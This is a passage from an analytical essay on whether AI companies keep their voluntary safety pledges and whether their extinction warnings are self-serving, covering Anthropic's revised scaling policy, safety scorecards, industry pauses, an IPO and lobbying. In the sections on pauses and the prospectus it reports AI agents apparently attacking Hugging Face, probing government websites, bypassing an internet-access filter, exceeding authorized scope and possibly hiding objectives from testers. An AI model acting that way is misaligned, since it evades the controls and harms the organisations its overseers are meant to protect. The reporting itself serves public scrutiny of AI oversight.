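A zero means the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have kept its promise without publishing any. This matters most for the promise to protect model weights, where 11 companies scored zero, because describing security arrangements can help thieves. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The higher figure can't be right. The commitment is scored on three questions and no company met all three, so the five companies that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

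Companies averaged only 34% on rewards for reporting flaws, and eight showed no evidence of offering any. Secrecy is a poor excuse, since a reward works only if people have heard of it.

Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling images and sound, many because they don't make models that produce either. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources, and no company showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology. These results fit the critics' prediction fairly well. But a company that would have acted anyway scores the same as one that acted because of its promise, so it's impossible to tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues think the main design flaw was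 that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises, and others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting out the thresholds at which it considered a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledges but said that governments would need to back them with regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

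When the deadline passed in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the AI testing nonprofit METR, lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by AI governance researchers at GovAI, reports that 12 companies, including Anthropic, have adopted such frameworks.

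Most of the leading American developers have kept the promise to publish a framework. Whether they would also keep the promise to stop depends first on whether their frameworks still include it.

### Grades for nine companies

The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing. These are the overall scores, with the grades in three of the six areas:

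| Company | Overall score | Existential safety | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

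The three leading companies do best at publishing information and worst at planning how to control systems more capable than today's. Reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit strategy for controlling such systems, and that they scored above the other companies because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

The institute has a side in this dispute. It gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement it organized against building superintelligence, and for answering its survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they can't explain much of the spread in grades. Critics from the AI ethics community have more reason to object to the "current harms" grades. Four of the nine indicators in that area are benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on such tests often track a model's general ability. The institute concedes that the area leaves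 out the concentration of power and environmental harm. It also had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful.

The grades measure practices, so a company that never promised anything can score as badly as one that broke its promises. In their comments, however, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, and its leadership can override its safety advisers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement for it.

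### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first framework of its kind from any company. The policy listed dangerous abilities and tied each to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it in the introduction as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. If a model in training became capable enough to need stricter security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard." Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, quoted on the institute's page for *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, said the pledge meant that Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed they had outgrown its ability to control them.

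The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. About the recommendations, the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The promises to delay are now in an appendix about competitors, and they apply only to models that could roughly double the recent pace of AI progress. This is how the two versions treat a model whose abilities have outrun its safeguards:

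| Situation | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause until the safeguards are in place | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are in place | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are as good as theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, though Anthropic might lower the required safeguards | No promise to delay |

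Anthropic wrote in February that the situation in the last row, where a responsible developer pauses while careless ones carry on, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because a footnote in the 2025 version said that if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards," while acknowledging the risk and pressing the US government to act. The 2026 version made this exception the general policy.

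Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials finish after more powerful models have come out. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to build the highest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report from the research organization RAND, which said that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

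The ambiguity is a real difficulty, but Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases, and it could have kept doing so. The third reason is the hardest to accept as a reason for weakening the promise, because a promise to pause is meant for exactly the case where the safeguards can't be built. The argument from competition is better. It holds that if Anthropic paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But a company in a competitive market could give the same reason for dropping any promise that put it at a disadvantage, including promises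 about bias testing or data workers' pay.

People who fear extinction also disagreed about the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated it as a matter of trust and wrote that the commitments Anthropic had abandoned included one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also reported Holden Karnofsky's defense of the change. Karnofsky, who pushed for it and wasn't at Anthropic when the company made the original commitments, thinks the mistake was making specific commitments and that public goals work better. But a company can miss a goal without breaking its word, so critics of self-governance would expect companies to prefer goals.

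The change also appears to conflict with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic said in 2025 its policy helped it satisfy. In Freshfields' summary, the promise not to develop or deploy makes no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic could answer that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. That is a fair reading of the Seoul text, which therefore does little to bind any company.

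Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed some of what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says they would have been weaker without the policy. But in the same month it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, dropping protection against employees with standing access to model weights. It said the threats it was guarding against didn't depend much on such people.

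Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times since February, and some of the changes made it stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, can now request external reviews and must approve the reviewers. The July version also says Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but nobody could show that the company had broken that promise.

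The policy is also evidence against one part of the safety-washing charge, that companies make promises to hold off laws. GovAI's researchers say that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But according to Anthropic, those laws require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so companies still write much of what they are legally held to.

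### A line that Anthropic held

Progressive critics care at least as much about military work as about pauses. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost the contract. This is the best available evidence that a company will give up business to keep a promise. The pressure to give way came from the government, which might otherwise have enforced safety rules.

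The same case shows that a promise may control little once a customer has the model. Reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike during the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If the company can't see how a customer uses its model, neither it nor outsiders can tell whether the customer has crossed those lines.

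### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work in August and September 2026 because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the August pause set its work back by weeks but did not prevent the release.

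The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the company itself decides when to resume.

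On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving it may be the most expensive of OpenAI's steps, and no public accident involving the model had forced the decision. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

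Anthropic took smaller steps. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

Outsiders could check much of what prompted these decisions. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, and METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. The pauses are harder to check because the public knows about them mainly from the companies' announcements, and about the shelved model from a newspaper's account of internal tests. Outsiders can see that a company has not released a model, but they can't see whether it has stopped training one.

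### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed putting third-party evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. He committed Anthropic to the first of these whatever others did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the Indian news agency ANI reported.

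Embedded evaluators could help verify pauses, because people working inside a company can tell whether a training run has really stopped. How much they would help depends on the terms they work under. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that developers often pay their outside testers and disclose little about what the testers may publish, and that outside testing of one OpenAI model finished only after staff had used it widely.

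Anthropic's existing rules for outside reviewers are stricter than that. A reviewer cannot have a financial interest in the company, and can publish criticism that doesn't disclose confidential information. But the rules require a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or if the company has heavily redacted a risk report that covers a very capable model. Anthropic may keep a review that the Trust requests private. In February, before the Trust had the power to request one, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require a review. Evaluators with the same independence and a wider remit would be a real change, though they could warn the public about a danger but not stop it. The pledge was less than a month old in early October, and the company that made it had reportedly refused to give its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute before release.

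### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Their promises cover internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding," according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The Associated Press used the word "self-police" in its headline.

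Five of the six had also signed the 2023 commitments, and they averaged 71% in Wang and colleagues' study. That is well above the average of all 16 companies, but the promises they missed were not minor. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it provides for an auditor, whereas the White House created no monitoring for the earlier commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic and DeepMind lacked an auditor. Wang and colleagues recommended that any future commitments be specific enough for the public to verify, so the accord's value depends on what the auditor examines and whether anyone outside sees the results.

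Critics mainly object that the promises aren't binding. Before the companies signed, Public Citizen had already responded to the industry's letter on cyberattacks by asking for binding rules. OpenAI, one of the signatories, had taken a similar position on 9 September, when it called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Trump is unlikely to introduce such rules, since by the middle of the month he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

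### Promises kept under pressure

The weakened pledges are better evidence than the pauses, though neither proves whether the critics were right. Anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's policy, and the 2026 version promises less about pausing. But comparing documents favors companies that write little down. DeepSeek has never published a safety framework, so it has no pledge to weaken. Anthropic looks worse in this comparison partly because it published its promises and a log of every change.

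The pauses are weaker evidence because they came after public embarrassments. Suppose a company that cares about safety would pause after something like the Hugging Face attack 90% of the time, and a company that cares only about its reputation would pause 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they seem roughly plausible, since both companies would want to be seen acting. Someone who initially thought OpenAI was equally likely to be either kind of company would be only 53% confident after the pause that it cared about safety.

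The refusal to the Pentagon is more informative, because a company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhere in between. OpenAI acted on its own tests, but during a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and days after its own training pause made the news.

For a critic who wants binding rules, the companies' motives may not matter much. If they paused only because people were watching, that is an argument for constant oversight. If they paused out of conviction, a law requiring the same thing would be a small burden, and it would also bind the rivals they say they must keep up with. Outsiders could learn more about a company's motives from a decision it made against its own interest when nobody was watching, and an embedded evaluator who was free to publish might report one.

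## Whether extinction warnings profit the companies

Critics who call extinction warnings a sales pitch claim that the warnings bring AI companies money or influence, and many add that the companies issue them for that reason. Outsiders rarely know a company's motives, but they can sometimes check whether its warnings are profitable. If the warnings mostly cost the companies money, both claims are less plausible.

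A warning could pay in four ways:

| Route | How the warning would pay | What we should see if it does | What would point to sincere fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Customers take danger as proof of power | Danger features in advertising, and orders rise after warnings | Companies repeat the warning to customers whom it puts off |
| Investment | Investors pay more for a technology that might change everything | Valuations rise after warnings, and companies stress the danger when they sell shares | Companies tell investors what safety will cost and accept a lower price |
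| Rules that shut out rivals | Large firms can bear new rules more easily than small ones | Companies ask for rules that they already meet and competitors don't | Companies back rules that could stop their own next model |
| A seat with regulators | Governments consult the people who seem to understand the danger | Companies that warn get access that others don't | Companies accept inspectors whom they didn't choose and can't overrule |

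Much of the usual evidence about why AI companies warn of extinction fits both fear and greed. A company with either motive would call for regulation and want its rivals to slow down along with it. A company close to building something dangerous is also likely to be worth a lot of money, so a warning just before a share sale, though it looks suspicious, could be sincere.

### Amodei's call to slow down

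The best test of whether extinction warnings profit the companies is Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to help build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

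He noted that such warnings get Anthropic accused of hype and of "regulatory capture", an industry bending rules or regulators to its own advantage. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may have reassured investors, but it makes the essay weaker evidence of sincerity, since an insincere company could make the same offer without giving anything up. He did not propose halting training, and the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators.

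Sam Altman agreed that companies should pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, pointed out that nobody had announced a moratorium on training and told Fortune, "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down."

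Readers disagreed about Amodei's proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share listing to a measure far too weak for the danger. Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus to US regulators. Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would not list in 2026, citing safety.

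### Customers and share prices

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the most careful case that the warnings sell the product. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history to justify all that capital to investors, and that nothing is more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. Since AI is profitable only if people adopt it everywhere, he counts the warnings by Coxon and Amodei as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

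Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that the companies use fear to win customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the commercials he describes, AI organizes a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. If the companies thought fear sold chatbots, some of it should appear in their commercials. Serazio could reply that news coverage spreads the fear for free, and that the commercials then make the product seem friendly. That is possible, but to show it he would need sales figures from before and after a warning, and he offers none.

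Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks the marketing theory has the incentives backwards. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians were using the researchers' warnings to demand hearings and pauses. A pause would hurt companies that have to grow quickly to justify their valuations, and he thought the episode could slow the momentum of both companies' share listings. He does think speaking out is good marketing for the whistleblowers themselves, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though he adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say.

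The stock market's first reaction to the warnings, on Monday 14 September, was mixed. *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Philadelphia index of chipmakers fell 6% in early trading and that SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost as much as 13.2% in Tokyo. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was down more than 3%. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by late morning in New York, Alphabet had risen almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. The Straits Times had Meta falling earlier in the day, so these figures depend on when they were taken. Luria's explanation was that in a slowdown the big cloud companies could stop building data centers and keep earning money from the ones they have, while their suppliers would lose orders.

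This counts against the idea that the warnings raise the value of AI stocks in general, but the evidence is less clear than Kantrowitz might like. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. SoftBank also had its own bad news, because Altman had just ruled out the listing that would have let it cash in. And investors were reacting to a proposed slowdown. A company that warned of extinction but proposed nothing might gain a reputation for power without the financial loss, and critics have good reason to be more suspicious of such warnings.

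### What Anthropic told its investors

A prospectus is a better place to look for the investment motive than an essay, because a company uses it to sell shares and investors can sue over what it misstates or leaves out. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might hide their objectives from testers. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the filing's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and considers these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings.

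But we would expect a long list of dangers whatever the company's motive. A company that discloses a risk is harder to sue when the risk comes true, so its lawyers want to include every risk. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic also presented the dangers mainly as threats to its business. It warned that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe, and that an accident at any AI company could damage the reputation of them all. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else. He argues that Britain's railway manias led to the prospectus for investors, and that AI now needs a second one for the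 public.

The tone is more revealing than the length. Mowshowitz (2026), who fears extinction, read the document closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If Anthropic used extinction to raise money, we would expect it to stress the risk in this document, with which it raised more money than any company before it. The founders' letter to shareholders comes closest to what Serazio describes. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," they wrote, adding that anything so powerful can serve ill as well as good. The letter does present danger as a sign of power, but so mildly that few people would call it doomsaying.

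Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus also casts doubt on Anthropic's sincerity. He understood the company to say that, apart from admitting the evaluators, it would not slow down unilaterally. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. In September Amodei had written that companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all". The two statements can be reconciled if all the rivals agree to go carefully, but anyone who had read only Amodei's essay would be surprised by the prospectus.

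Anthropic went public at $83 a share, above its target range of $70 to $78, and the shares closed their first day, 19 November, at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The founders sold more than 23 million of their shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put their combined stake at nearly $150 billion. The founders therefore have a financial interest in how powerful AI looks.

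It is unclear whether the warnings helped Anthropic's IPO. Prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They cut that to $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and cut it again after the Nasdaq 100 index dropped 6.4% on 5 November. The buyers seem to have been responding to earnings and the market. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year grew to $16.3 billion, from $1.2 billion a year earlier, which would attract investors even if the company had never mentioned extinction. Index funds, which have to buy whatever joins the index, also accounted for part of the demand.

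So Kantrowitz was wrong to fear for Anthropic's listing, though the warnings may still have hurt the company. Altman's decision supports Kantrowitz more, but it was not clearly a sacrifice. In October, two people told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments from private investors before Anthropic listed. A company that can raise money privately at a valuation above a trillion dollars gives up less by not listing than a smaller company would.

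### Barriers against rivals

Steve Eisman, the investor whom *The Big Short* made famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, has a different theory of how the warnings profit the companies. "I think this is all nonsense," he said on CNBC, as quoted by Asianet Newsable. He said the AI companies have realized that they have no moats, meaning nothing that keeps competitors out, and are trying to "manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Chamath Palihapitiya, another investor, wrote on X that Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, complained of "regulatory monopolies".

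The details of the proposals support this theory only in part. The Decoder describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, with third-party audits and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and meet a size threshold, such as earning over $500 million from AI, so start-ups would be exempt. It would cover OpenAI and Google, which can afford auditors as easily as Anthropic can.

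Other parts of Amodei's plan would protect his company more directly. He wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China and measures against unauthorized distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Distillation means training a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. A ban on it would protect a leading company's product from copying, which is close to what Eisman means by a moat. A ban could also improve safety, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. Either motive would lead to the same rule, so we can't tell from the proposal which one Amodei has.

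The slowdown itself might also pay, if everyone joined. Suppose two AI companies each earn $30 billion a year and spend $20 billion on racing each other. If both slow down, each earns $28 billion and spends $8 billion. If only one slows down, it earns $12 billion, while the other earns $45 billion and still spends $20 billion. These are the first company's yearly profits, in billions of dollars, on these invented figures:

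| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Company races** | 10 | 25 |
| **Company slows down** | 4 | 20 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and make $10 billion. A binding agreement would give each of them $20 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is one reason that agreements between competitors to hold back draw suspicion under antitrust law. Lawfare calls a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the companies already worry that working together on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny.

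A company that feared extinction would want the same agreement as one that cared only about profits, and executives at both would say that they would slow down if the others did. The two differ in whether they would ever accept the bottom left square of the table, where a company slows down alone and loses by it. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 come closest to that, with the reservations that apply to any pause after a public embarrassment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead. The example that outsiders can check best is Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon.

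The figures also depend on nobody else catching up. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to close the gap. If so, the leaders gain only from a slowdown that applies to every company behind them, including those in China.

### Why Nvidia and Meta don't warn

Some people who gain from AI's reputation for power have not joined in the talk of extinction, which suggests that it is not simply advertising. Nvidia may gain more than any other company, but Jensen Huang, who ran it until he resigned in November 2026, rejected calls for a broad slowdown and said that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to be careful. Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research group and has as much reason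 as anyone to want people excited about AI, called the fears "much more science fiction than science" and the warnings a "wave of PR".

This fits poorly with the claim about advertising. It fits Eisman's argument better, because the pattern roughly follows who would gain from a slowdown. Nvidia sells chips and would lose orders, while Meta, which was behind, would lose its chance to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic lead, and their chiefs want everyone to go slower. Musk fits the pattern less well because xAI was also behind, but he offered no definite change to his own companies' plans.

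Self-interest could equally explain why Huang and Zuckerberg don't warn of extinction, so their calm is no better evidence than Amodei's alarm. Nvidia was one of the companies that bought Anthropic shares privately in November, despite Anthropic's warnings.

### What the companies lobbied for

Lobbying costs money and draws less attention than a speech, so it can show what a company wants when it isn't trying to impress the public. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke licenses. Critics saw this as a request for a barrier to competitors, though he also wanted to exempt start-ups and open-source projects below a capability threshold. The next month Time magazine reported that OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union to soften its AI Act. In a 2022 paper sent to officials, the company argued that its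 GPT-3 model was not in itself a "high-risk" system, the category of legal products that faced the heaviest duties under the Act.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The barrier theory doesn't predict this. A company that wanted licensing to keep rivals out would have kept asking for it, and so would a company that feared its own models, since both the rivals and the models had become stronger. The change fits a simpler explanation, that Altman adjusted to his audience because he most wanted to stay on good terms with the people who write the rules. Senators were worried about ChatGPT in 2023 and about China by 2025.

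In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of developers of the largest models. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2026 both companies backed auditing bills in California. For OpenAI, at least, that is a real move toward binding rules, but an audit is also a fixed cost that a large company can easily afford. How much such a law would constrain them depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether a bad audit can stop a release.

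The industry's political spending mostly supported light regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favor that approach, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up political funds of its own. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic's gift could reflect sincere fear of AI or a wish for rules that shut out competitors. The larger sums spent in favor of light regulation suggest that most of the industry's donors expect to gain more from having few rules than from rules that shut out competitors.

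Research on regulatory capture offers similar evidence. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry gets its way. The experts mainly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers think about, and 13 named direct advocacy. The progressive charge against extinction warnings has the most support on agenda-setting, because a company can steer lawmakers toward future dangers without asking for any particular rule. But the study reports the opinions of only 17 people and didn't measure whether the warnings had changed any law.

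Access to regulators is the companies' most visible benefit, but it is also the hardest to trace to the warnings. By November Amodei was proposing five principles for federal legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Few people outside the industry can get that kind of access. Yet Nvidia and Meta signed the White House accord in September on the same terms as Anthropic and OpenAI, with a president who called fears about AI "a hoax".

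## Whether extinction talk draws attention from present harms

Even if extinction warnings don't benefit AI companies, they could still draw attention away from present harms. According to PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence extinction warning in 2023 "self-serving hype" and argued that such talk distracts the public and regulators from exploited labor, stolen data and the energy AI consumes. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, already thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing issues.

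Extinction talk could displace public concern, research effort and money, or items on lawmakers' agendas. A person can worry about both biased hiring software and rogue AI without worrying less about either, but foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees hold a limited number of hearings each year. Surveys of public opinion therefore can't show whether extinction talk displaces grants or laws that address present harms.

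### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, made up of 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Two other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but they had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

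Respondents then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading the extinction headlines affected these ratings. The number in parentheses is a P value, corrected for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. It is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

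| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

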